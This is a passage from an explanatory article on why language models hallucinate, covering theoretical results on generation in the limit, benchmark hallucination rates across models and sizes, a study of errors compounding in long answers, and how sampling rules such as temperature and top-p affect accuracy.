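The rule has serious practical limits. It would have to compare all possible distributions with all surviving fact sets, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge is computationally inefficient. The prior knowledge also has to be right. Suppose Ana actually lived in Vienna for ten years, then in Berlin for ten, then in Vienna for another ten. Every surviving interval would include most or all of the Berlin years, so a model that picked days evenly from the whole range would be wrong about a third of the time, even with more documents.

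The guarantee also fails if the algorithm has to return a model from a fixed class, as it does when a developer trains a particular architecture. Suppose there are two candidate fact sets of 100 statements each, with one statement in common, and the class contains two models, each uniform over one of the sets. If the source only produces the shared statement, nothing in the training data shows which set is real. The algorithm has to pick a model without evidence, and if it picks the wrong one, 99% of the model's output is false. Wu and colleagues prove that learning within a fixed class can work if the source is informative enough, meaning that the class contains a single model that rarely errs under any of the fact sets that remain plausible after training.

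Finally, the examples have to be random for a finite VC dimension to guarantee that the share of false outputs falls towards zero. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails if an opponent chooses the examples, but that a finite Littlestone dimension restores it. This stricter measure is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible predictor of yes/no labels. If it equals d, the number of false outputs in T rounds is at most a constant times d·log₂(1 + T/d). With d = 10 and a constant of one, that limit is about 67 false outputs after 1,000 rounds (roughly 7%) and about 100 after 10,000 (1%).

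### Can a model avoid falsehoods and still cover everything?

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an algorithm and an opponent, who is borrowed from older research on learning languages from examples. A "language" in this research is any infinite set of valid strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about a subject. The opponent secretly picks a language K from a known list, which may be infinite, and reveals the strings of K one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm has to output a string that the opponent hasn't revealed, and it gets no feedback on whether its outputs are right. The algorithm "generates in the limit" if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

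In 1967, Mark Gold proved that the harder task of naming K, known as identification in the limit, is impossible even for some simple lists of languages. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable list, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

To see how the tasks differ, suppose K is an evenly spaced sequence of whole numbers that either starts somewhere and runs upwards forever, or runs forever in both directions. Once 3 and 8 have appeared, 13, 18, 23 and so on must also be in K. The algorithm can keep producing such numbers without ever determining whether −2 is in K.

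With other lists, there may be no new string that belongs to every language consistent with the examples. An algorithm that uses the first language on the list that fits the examples, and moves on when a new example contradicts it, might keep producing strings outside K. If a language earlier on the list than K contains all of K plus other strings, no example from K will ever contradict it, so the algorithm would never move past it.

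Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by preferring smaller languages. At step t, their algorithm takes the first t languages on the list and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. A remaining language is critical if every remaining language before it on the list contains it. The algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical language.

For example, suppose the list begins with the positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 4, and that K is the even numbers. The opponent reveals 8, 12, 24 and 40, which rules out the multiples of 3. The other three languages are critical, so the algorithm outputs a new multiple of 4, which is correct because every multiple of 4 is even. In general, K becomes critical after finitely many steps and stays critical, and every critical language further down the list is a subset of K. Once K is critical and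 the algorithm has reached it on the list, every output is therefore valid.

However, the algorithm in this example leaves out half of the even numbers, including 2, 6 and 10. As it considers more of the list, it may move to sparser and sparser subsets of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare its early errors, made when its chosen language is too large, to hallucination. They compare the later narrowing to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of valid output.

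A guarantee "in the limit" is also weak. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for a finite list of languages, but infinite lists may have no such number. Li and colleagues give the example of a list where each language contains all strings except a finite set. An algorithm can eventually stop making errors on any of these languages. But after any number of rounds, some language on the list fits all the examples so far and makes all the algorithm's outputs wrong.

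Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could combine validity with breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most lists of languages it can't. They require that, as the training set grows, the model eventually can output every string of K that isn't in the training data and no string outside K. If a list doesn't allow identification in the limit, no generator in a broad class can meet both requirements. The class includes every system that writes one token at a time, even if it also calls tools such as a code interpreter.

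The proof is by contradiction. If a model's support matched K exactly, an algorithm could test whether a string belongs to K by checking whether the model can produce it. This check always finishes for a system that writes one token at a time, because a string has finitely many tokens. The algorithm could then compare the support with the listed languages on more and more strings and discard any language that didn't match, including those that are too large. It would eventually identify K, which is impossible for these lists. In the example of evenly spaced numbers, a model with full breadth must be able to produce −2 if K runs in both directions, and a valid model must not produce it if K starts at 3.

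Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently studied the same trade-off in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Later proofs by both groups show that the obstacle extends beyond systems that write one token at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues also tried weaker versions of the goal, such as letting the model omit any finite number of valid strings. These are also impossible if the set of strings the model can produce must eventually stop changing.

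Under these theorems, a model fails if its support contains a single false string, even one with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. A softmax model with no truncation fails automatically, since its support contains every string. The trade-off therefore matters most for systems that set some probabilities to exactly zero, which must either keep some falsehoods or exclude some truths. It doesn't determine how often a model with full breadth has to hallucinate, which could be almost never.

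### Why negative examples help

The obstacle disappears if the algorithm also receives invalid strings labeled as such. Choosing the first language that fits the examples then works. A language larger than K contains some string outside K, and when that string appears with the label "invalid", the algorithm can discard the language. It therefore reaches K after finitely many steps and stays there. In the example with 3 and 8, learning that −2 is invalid rules out every sequence that runs in both directions.

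Gold showed that such labels make identification possible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to build a generator that achieves validity and full breadth in the limit. They see it as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, which can indicate what a model should not write as well as what it should.

The result assumes that every string eventually appears with a label, which no feedback process could achieve. How much a smaller set of labels helps depends on the subject. A single label can rule out infinitely many sequences of numbers, but learning that a stranger wasn't born on 3 March still leaves 364 dates and doesn't help predict anyone else's birthday.

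### What if some errors are acceptable?

A user might accept a system that never stops making errors if the errors are rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) therefore measures the share of steps at which an algorithm errs in the long run. It covers uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already makes only finitely many errors on countable ones.

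In one collection, the strings are arranged in an infinite tree in which every node has two branches. A node at depth i holds i strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one path down from the root. Once the opponent reveals one string from a node, the algorithm knows that the node's other strings are valid too. It has to guess only when the opponent reveals the last string in a node. By the time the opponent has revealed every string in 100 nodes, it has revealed at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings, so the algorithm has erred in at most about 2% of steps. After 1,000 nodes, the figure is at most 0.2%. The error rate falls towards zero, but the errors never stop, because the opponent can always continue down a branch that doesn't contain the algorithm's latest guess.

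Other collections are harder. For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest possible. The lowest possible rate is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The opponent can always reveal a number larger than any that either side has named so far. This skips all of the algorithm's guesses, so the algorithm never produces a correct new number. As with birthdays, the examples contain no information about the rest of the set.

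Allowing errors doesn't always make breadth possible either. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages from which an algorithm can generate with finitely many errors, but it can cover only a vanishing share of the language. Allowing more errors, even at every step, doesn't increase that share. For countable collections, an algorithm can give up full breadth and still cover much of the language. One by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei makes finitely many errors and covers at least half of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of its strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat the opponent's examples, which can make up the other half. Computer programs can define only countably many languages, so this result applies to any collection of them.

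### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some researchers argue that no restriction could eliminate hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, consider a simplified world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function that a computer could calculate. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

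Their proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some collection, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number on the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. Model 31, for example, is wrong on question 31 and every later question.

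Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in real language models, whatever their architecture or training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and calls hallucination-free models "mathematically impossible".

The proof is valid, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It defines the correct answers based on the models' answers, so it shows only that each model would be wrong in some possible world. It gives no reason to think that we live in that world, or that people would ask the questions the model gets wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that such errors can be so rare that they don't matter in practice. Suppose people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on. Model 31 would be wrong on infinitely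 many questions, but users would encounter an error only about once in a billion questions.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". If the database contains the chemical symbol for gold, diagonalization can make that answer wrong only in an imagined world where the symbol isn't Au. If a question is outside the database, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the correct answer, but the usual definition doesn't, because "I don't know" isn't a plausible falsehood. The theorem and the counterexample are therefore compatible, and much of the dispute is about what counts as a hallucination.

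Xu and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a model that never answers never hallucinates and that their main theorem doesn't apply to systems that get information from an external knowledge base. They claim more narrowly that any model that answers questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world".

Their argument from limited computing time is more relevant to real systems. Listing every string of n characters over a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a million when n is 20. A model whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of n can't finish the list for large n, so it must either decline the task or get it wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that adding parameters lets a model capture more complicated functions, and so can remove some errors, but that even with more layers its computing time still grows only as a fixed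 power of n.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses classical results about computability to show that there is a limit to how much a system that may abstain can answer without ever being wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. A program could search through all possible proofs, answering "yes" if it finds a proof of a sentence and "no" if it finds a refutation, but the search would never end on a sentence that the theory doesn't settle. A usable system has to stop at some point and say "I don't know". Imamura shows that any program that always stops and never gives a wrong answer must decline to answer for some sentences that the theory does settle.

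*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. A system that never errs and answers every rewording of a question consistently must work out when to say "I don't know", which requires a setting that determines when it gives up.

These limits apply only to subjects that are rich enough. An algorithm can correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, although Imamura notes that this does not guarantee that a real language model will do so. Birthdays are simpler still, since a finite table can hold them all.

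## Do larger language models hallucinate more in practice?

In theory, size helps with patterns that a small model can't represent, but not with birthdays that never appear in the training data. Only measurement can show the combined effect in real models, and the result depends a good deal on what one counts.

### Two ways of counting

The overall hallucination rate is the share of all responses that are hallucinations. The conditional hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers a share a of all questions correctly, then

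overall rate = (1 − a) × conditional rate

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, that shows how much the choice matters. Its 6,000 factual questions cover 42 topics and come from academic and industry sources (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The company publishes the conditional rate as the "hallucination rate" and treats partly correct answers like abstentions.

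In mid-2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, answered 25.1% of the questions correctly and had a conditional rate of 28.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.6% correctly and had a conditional rate of 35.9% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Out of 1,000 questions, GLM-5.2 would therefore get 251 right and 210 wrong, and Claude Opus 4.8 would get 466 right and 192 wrong. GLM-5.2 has the lower conditional rate but the higher overall rate (21.0% against 19.2%), because it answered fewer questions correctly, which left more that it could get wrong.

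The overall rate measures how often a user will receive a false answer, and the conditional rate measures how often a model gives one when it doesn't know the correct answer. Neither rewards correct answers, so a program that answers "I don't know" to every question gets the best possible score, zero, on both. Someone who has just received an answer may care more about the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is about 46% for GLM-5.2 and 29% for Claude Opus 4.8.

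The two rates can also move in opposite directions as models grow. Suppose a larger model answers 50% of questions correctly and a smaller one 25%. If the larger model's conditional rate were 42% and the smaller one's 28%, their overall rates would both be 21%.

Press reports sometimes confuse a conditional hallucination rate with the share of all answers that are false. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model hallucinates 4.2% of the time on factual questions. But this is a conditional rate, and the overall share must be lower.

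### Large and small models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed the questions that had become too easy. The table shows results for several leading models on both versions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Version | Correct | Conditional rate | Overall rate | Wrong among attempted answers |
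|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 25.1% | 28.1% | 21.0% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 46.6% | 35.9% | 19.2% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 63% | 51% | 19% | 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.1 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 13% |

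The version 1 figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), and most of the version 1.1 figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the current standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which list an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Since it doesn't answer 21% of the questions correctly, its conditional rate is about 57%. The most accurate model therefore gives a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, but it is still wrong less often overall than Claude Opus 5.5.

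Results on the two versions aren't comparable. Gemini 4 Argon's conditional rate is 15% on one and 4% on the other. Removing easy questions is unlikely to explain this, because the conditional rate excludes questions that a model gets right. Something else about the questions, the grading or the model probably changed. Leaked questions don't seem to be a problem, because net scores on the company's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models.

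The models with the lowest conditional rates are an odd mix. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon with medium reasoning and Gemini 4 Argon tie for the lowest at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, at 8%. In the September standings on the older questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. An overall rate can't exceed the conditional rate, so LFM3-1.7B answers falsely on at most 8% of questions, and its rate is lower than Claude Fable 5.2's by either measure. It declines or only partly answers at least nine in ten of the questions it doesn't get right, and would be a poor reference work despite its low rate.

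At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that larger models tended to answer more questions correctly. The most accurate was xAI's Grok 4, which has 3 trillion parameters according to Elon Musk. But size did not predict the net score well. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored higher than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its conditional rate was only 51%, among the lowest at the time. All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. A year later, on a harder set of questions, the leading model gives between six and seven right answers for each wrong one.

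A leaderboard can't isolate the effect of size, though. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, and models also differ in how readily they decline to answer.

### When researchers control the data or the questions

The cleanest way to test the effect of size is to train models of different sizes on the same facts. Jiri Hron and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained the models on a database of facts that link one thing to another, such as a person to a place of birth, so they knew exactly what each model had read. They counted an error as a hallucination only if the correct answer appeared word for word in the training data. Larger models hallucinated less, and so did models that trained for longer.

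To hallucinate on no more than 5% of the training facts, a model had to be roughly ten times larger than the standard rule of the time recommended for that amount of data. This supports Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes some hallucinations. In the imaginary town, a small network might get many of the 800 birthdays in its training data wrong, and a larger one could get them all right. The experiment doesn't cover facts missing from the training data, like the other 200 birthdays.

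*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tests models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some are impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others name something that sounds real but doesn't exist, such as "serde_ultra", a made-up package for the programming language Rust. A response counts as a hallucination if the model writes code as though the request made sense, even if it first admits a problem.

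They gave these requests to 17 open models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, which hallucinated on 54% of them and refused 31%. The results for the smallest and largest models were:

| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 61% |

For packages in Rust and JavaScript, even the largest models hallucinated on 85% of requests. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, hallucinated on all 22 requests. When asked about a nonexistent JavaScript package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. Of the 17 models, 16 answered this request as if the package existed. Such hallucinations are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for people to install the package.

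The difference between the two rows fits the theory. A more capable network can learn general principles for recognizing impossible tasks, and these apply to many requests. Package names are more like birthdays, in that no principle explains why one plausible name exists and another doesn't. The model has to memorize the names it has seen and treat a name's absence as evidence that the package doesn't exist. When the fake name was a misspelling of a real package, models detected it 86% of the time, probably because they had learned the real name, but they accepted correctly spelled fictional names 94% of the time.

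These models also differ in more than size. MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 23%, much better than the larger DeepSeek-V3.2's results on packages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, had the same overall rate. Differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained only 15%. Presenting a task as routine work instead of as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points.

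Dasu and colleagues also included 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, to catch models that refuse too much. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these was a wrongful refusal, so the models were not too cautious. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 130 of 138 test cases, so judging errors are unlikely to account for a difference as large as that between 84% and 32%.

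### Older results in which bigger was worse

Some respectable evidence, most of it now old, suggests that larger models hallucinate more. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote TruthfulQA, a test of questions that many people answer wrongly, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The larger models of the time did worse than the smaller ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, summarizes the reason as imitation of human misconceptions. A model that predicts web text more accurately will also predict its popular errors more accurately, unless further training corrects this. This is a problem with the data and the training objective, and it doesn't imply that larger models invent more facts, such as people's birthdays. The trend also didn't last long. Among Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023, the larger ones scored better on the same test.

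In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Early models often avoided a question or gave a useless reply. Larger models with more training in following instructions avoided fewer questions, but many of their additional answers were plausible and wrong. They therefore hallucinated more often, even though they also got more answers right. The increase reflects their greater tendency to answer at least as much as their size.

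OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, also drew attention for its hallucinations. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33%, about twice the 16% of its predecessor, o1. But it also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. The o4-mini model did worst of the three, with a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%. OpenAI attributed this to its smaller size, since smaller models know less about the world.

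Later OpenAI models still guess often, but less than before. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5's conditional rate was more than three times that of the best model of late 2025, which puts GPT-5 at around 80% or higher. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra's conditional rate on the same version was 51%.

Answer length can also distort these comparisons. Suppose one model writes answers with five claims each, 20% of them false, and another writes answers with 20 claims each, 10% of them false. If errors are independent, about 67% of the first model's answers contain at least one falsehood, compared with 88% of the second's. The second model looks worse when whole answers are scored, even though its error rate per claim is half the first model's.

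### Do the long answers of larger models get worse faster?

Chakrabarti makes the strongest recent case against large models, based on their long answers. His abstract begins with the claim that bigger language models are less reliable. He tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, along with smaller sets of Llama 3 and OLMo 3 models, all without extended reasoning. He took the prompts from three benchmarks. FActScore contains requests for biographies, LongFact++ covers a wide range of topics, and WildHallucinations contains questions about people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

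Claude, using web search, checked whether each claim in the answers had support. Chakrabarti then estimated how often claims are unsupported at the start of an answer, and by what proportion this rate rises by the end. On LongFact++, the smallest Qwen3 model starts with 63.0% of its claims unsupported, and the rate rises by 13.9% of that figure. The largest starts at 11.1% and rises by 152.8%. Larger models thus start out much more accurate but deteriorate faster. Multiplying these figures gives approximate rates at the end of an answer:

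| Benchmark | Qwen3-0.6B, start | Qwen3-0.6B, end | Qwen3-32B, start | Qwen3-32B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 97.0% | 98.6% | 13.8% | 45.5% |
| LongFact++ | 63.0% | 71.8% | 11.1% | 28.1% |
| WildHallucinations | 89.0% | 91.9% | 45.0% | 85.4% |

The larger model is more accurate throughout. On LongFact++, its error rate at the end of an answer is much lower than the smaller model's at the start. These end rates are rough because the starting rates and the increases come from different statistical fits, but the averages over whole answers are consistent with them. About 63% of the smaller model's claims are unsupported, compared with 25% of the larger model's. If "reliable" means that a reader can trust what the model writes, the paper's title is wrong about these two models.

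WildHallucinations is the best evidence for Chakrabarti's side. On this benchmark, the large model's advantage shrinks from 44 percentage points at the start of an answer to about 7 at the end. The 32-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse on average than the 14-billion-parameter one, with 37.1% of its claims supported compared with 42.3%. The estimated increases on this benchmark are quite uncertain, but readers have reason to be suspicious of the last paragraphs of a long answer about an obscure subject, whatever the model's size.

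The headline result is that degradation grows up to 39-fold with model size. This figure comes from FActScore, where the rate of unsupported claims rises by 5.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and 229.6% for Qwen3-32B, relative to each model's starting rate. But the smaller model starts at 90.1%, so its rate could rise by at most 11%. Even if all its claims had become unsupported, the ratio would have been about 21. Much of the 39-fold difference therefore reflects how little room the smaller model had to get worse. The underlying effect is real, though. On LongFact++, the larger model's rate also rises by more percentage points, about 17 against 9.

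### How one error leads to another

One possible reason for the decline is snowballing, in which a model makes a mistake and then writes further falsehoods that fit it. For example, a model that gives the wrong city for a person's birth may then invent a school there. Chakrabarti calculated the probability that a claim is unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported, and divided it by the probability when the previous claim was supported. He used only answers that contained both kinds of claim, to reduce the influence of hard topics. The ratio rose from 1.08 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

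The absolute figures again look better for the larger model. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.29 for the larger. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which was about 0.80 for the smaller model and about 0.50 for the larger. An unsupported claim raises the chance of another by more in the larger model, but the larger model's next claim is still more likely to be supported than the smaller model's.

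To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, which he calls an oracle. For each possible next token x, let

d(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. A large positive d means that the model considers a token far more likely than the oracle does. If we draw tokens from the model's own distribution, the average of d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average of d² then splits into two parts:

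average of d² = KL² + variance of d

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Suppose a biography has reached the words "was born in", and the possible next tokens are Vienna, Graz and Berlin. The model gives them probabilities of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, and the oracle gives them 0.77, 0.20 and 0.03. The values of d are about −0.49, 0.50 and 1.90. Their average, weighted by the model's probabilities, is 0.31, so squared bias is 0.10. Risk is the variance, 0.82. It makes up nearly 90% of the total, mainly because the model gives Berlin much more probability than the oracle does.

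The model's entropy depends only on its own three probabilities, so it would be the same even if the oracle agreed with the model exactly and the risk were zero. Chakrabarti concludes that the model can't detect risk. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't rule out a signal inside the network that happens to track risk. Entropy itself does so briefly, since both jump when a model makes its first unsupported claim. Entropy then halves in less than one token, whereas risk takes three to five.

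Tools that detect hallucinations from a model's own uncertainty may miss errors that follow from earlier ones, because a model can show little uncertainty about the consequences of a false premise. One such tool, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Its scores were 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, although the later ones were almost four times as common.

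Chakrabarti also found that risk made up a growing share of the total as models got larger, from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. Both risk and squared bias shrank in absolute terms, but squared bias shrank faster. The distribution of d also became more heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, large disagreements accounted for more of its variation. He takes this to mean that larger models disagree with the oracle less often but more drastically. However, he uses kurtosis, which measures tails relative to the overall spread, so it can rise even while the largest disagreements get smaller.

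### Reducing risk with the help of a stronger model

Correlations between neighboring errors could still come from the subject matter, because some parts of a person's life are harder to know about than others. Chakrabarti therefore intervened directly. He ran an oracle alongside each model, waited until the model had made an unsupported claim, and then altered its probabilities wherever the two models disagreed by more than a set threshold. The new probabilities are proportional to

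p_M(x) × exp(−λ(d(x) − μ)² + ν·d(x))

Here μ is the original average of d. The λ term penalizes tokens whose d is far from μ, which reduces the variance. The ν term keeps the average equal to μ. The procedure, which he calls contraction, therefore reduces risk at each step without changing bias.

In the example of the three cities, a contraction that halves Berlin's probability gives Vienna 0.33, Graz 0.57 and Berlin 0.10. The variance falls by about 40%, and the average of d is still 0.31. Vienna has become less likely, even though the oracle gives it the highest probability, because its d was also some distance from the average. The method mostly suppresses continuations that have a very low probability under the oracle, rather than simply substituting the oracle's answer for the model's.

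For six models from three families, contraction reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74%, or 13–33 percentage points. The length of the answers changed by no more than 0.5%, so shorter answers don't explain the reduction. When Chakrabarti applied the contraction only between one unsupported claim and the next claim, it prevented 21–60% of the second errors. These results are good evidence that a model's output after an error depends partly on the method used to choose words, and not only on the model's knowledge.

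The experiment is weaker evidence about size. It shows that removing risk helps at every size tested, but not that growth in risk explains why larger models deteriorate faster. The 35–74% range uses the best setting for each model, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than a setting chosen in advance would. The intervention starts only after the first unsupported claim, so it can't prevent that one.

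Contraction also has a practical limitation, which Chakrabarti acknowledges by calling the result a ceiling. It needs a stronger model at every step, and anyone who has one could just ask it the question. Adjusting the temperature can't replace contraction, because it uses only the model's own probabilities and changes the average of d along with the variance. In the terms of the popular hypothesis, narrowing the distribution reduced hallucination here, but the information about which tokens to suppress came from outside the model.

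### What can change at a fixed size?

If size were the main cause of hallucination, models of the same size should hallucinate at similar rates, and sometimes they do. GLM-5.2 and its predecessor, GLM-5.1, both have 744 billion parameters. Although GLM-5.2 scores 11 points higher on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, the company found that its conditional rate was almost the same, at 28.1% compared with 29.4% for GLM-5.1, and that both models attempted 47% of questions.

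In other cases, the rate changes a lot while knowledge stays about the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's conditional rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis lists their accuracies as 55% and 56%. On these figures, hallucinations fell by about 16 or 17 per 100 responses, while the number of correct answers barely changed. Google hasn't disclosed the size of either model, but a change in size would normally have changed how much the model knew. Training that affects when a model declines to answer is the more likely explanation.

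Settings matter as well as training. Gemini 4 Carbon's conditional rate is 4% with medium reasoning and 11% with high reasoning. The figures come from different dates, so a model update could be partly responsible. But if both tests used the same network, its size can't explain the nearly threefold difference.

A network's structure can also vary while its number of parameters stays the same. Chakrabarti cites an experiment of this kind that he ran with Nirmal Balachundhar in 2025, described in *Neural diversity regularizes hallucinations in language models*. Their network processes each input along several parallel paths, and training pushes the paths to represent the input differently. This reduced hallucination without extra parameters or data.

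Averaging several paths might reduce errors, especially if the paths make different mistakes. If four paths make errors of equal variance with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them lowers the variance by only 15%, because they mostly make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2, it lowers the variance by 60%. Averaging can remove errors that differ between paths, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training data they all share.

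## Does sampling only the likeliest words reduce hallucination?

A language model's parameters determine the probability of each possible next token, and a separate sampling rule determines which one is picked. Changing this rule is the easiest way to narrow a model's output because it needs no further training, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it. Restricting the choice to the likeliest tokens prevents falsehoods that come from randomly picking an unlikely one, but it can't remove a falsehood to which the model gives the highest probability, and may make it more frequent.

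### Five rules for picking a token

Suppose a biography has reached the words "was born in", and the model gives Vienna a probability of 0.50, Graz 0.25, Linz 0.15, Salzburg 0.07 and Berlin 0.03. With no narrowing, the software draws a city according to these probabilities. It can also apply one of the following rules:

- **Temperature** divides every score by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to the earlier rule of raising each probability to the power 1/T. Values of T below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it.
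- **Greedy decoding** always picks the most likely token. Temperature approaches this rule as T falls to zero, so people often call it "temperature zero".
- **Top-k** keeps the k most likely tokens.
- **Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- **Min-p** keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the highest one.

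Top-k, top-p and min-p are truncation rules, which remove some candidate words before the software rescales the remaining probabilities. The table shows how several rules affect the probabilities of the five cities.

| City | No narrowing | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.4 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.50 | 0.734 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Graz | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.333 | 0 |
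| Linz | 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Salzburg | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Berlin | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, if calibrated | 34% | 42% | 37% | 42% | 50% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results. Top-p stops at Linz, where the running total reaches 0.90. Min-p sets its threshold at 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20, which only Vienna and Graz pass.

The last row assumes that the model is calibrated, so the top answer is right half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. An unrestricted draw is then right with probability 0.50² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.07² + 0.03², or about 34%. Every rule in the table improves on this, but none can exceed 50%, the probability of the top answer. But the improvement is an average over many people. For someone born in Salzburg, an unrestricted draw is right 7% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 cuts this to 1.4%, and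 the other rules never produce the right answer.

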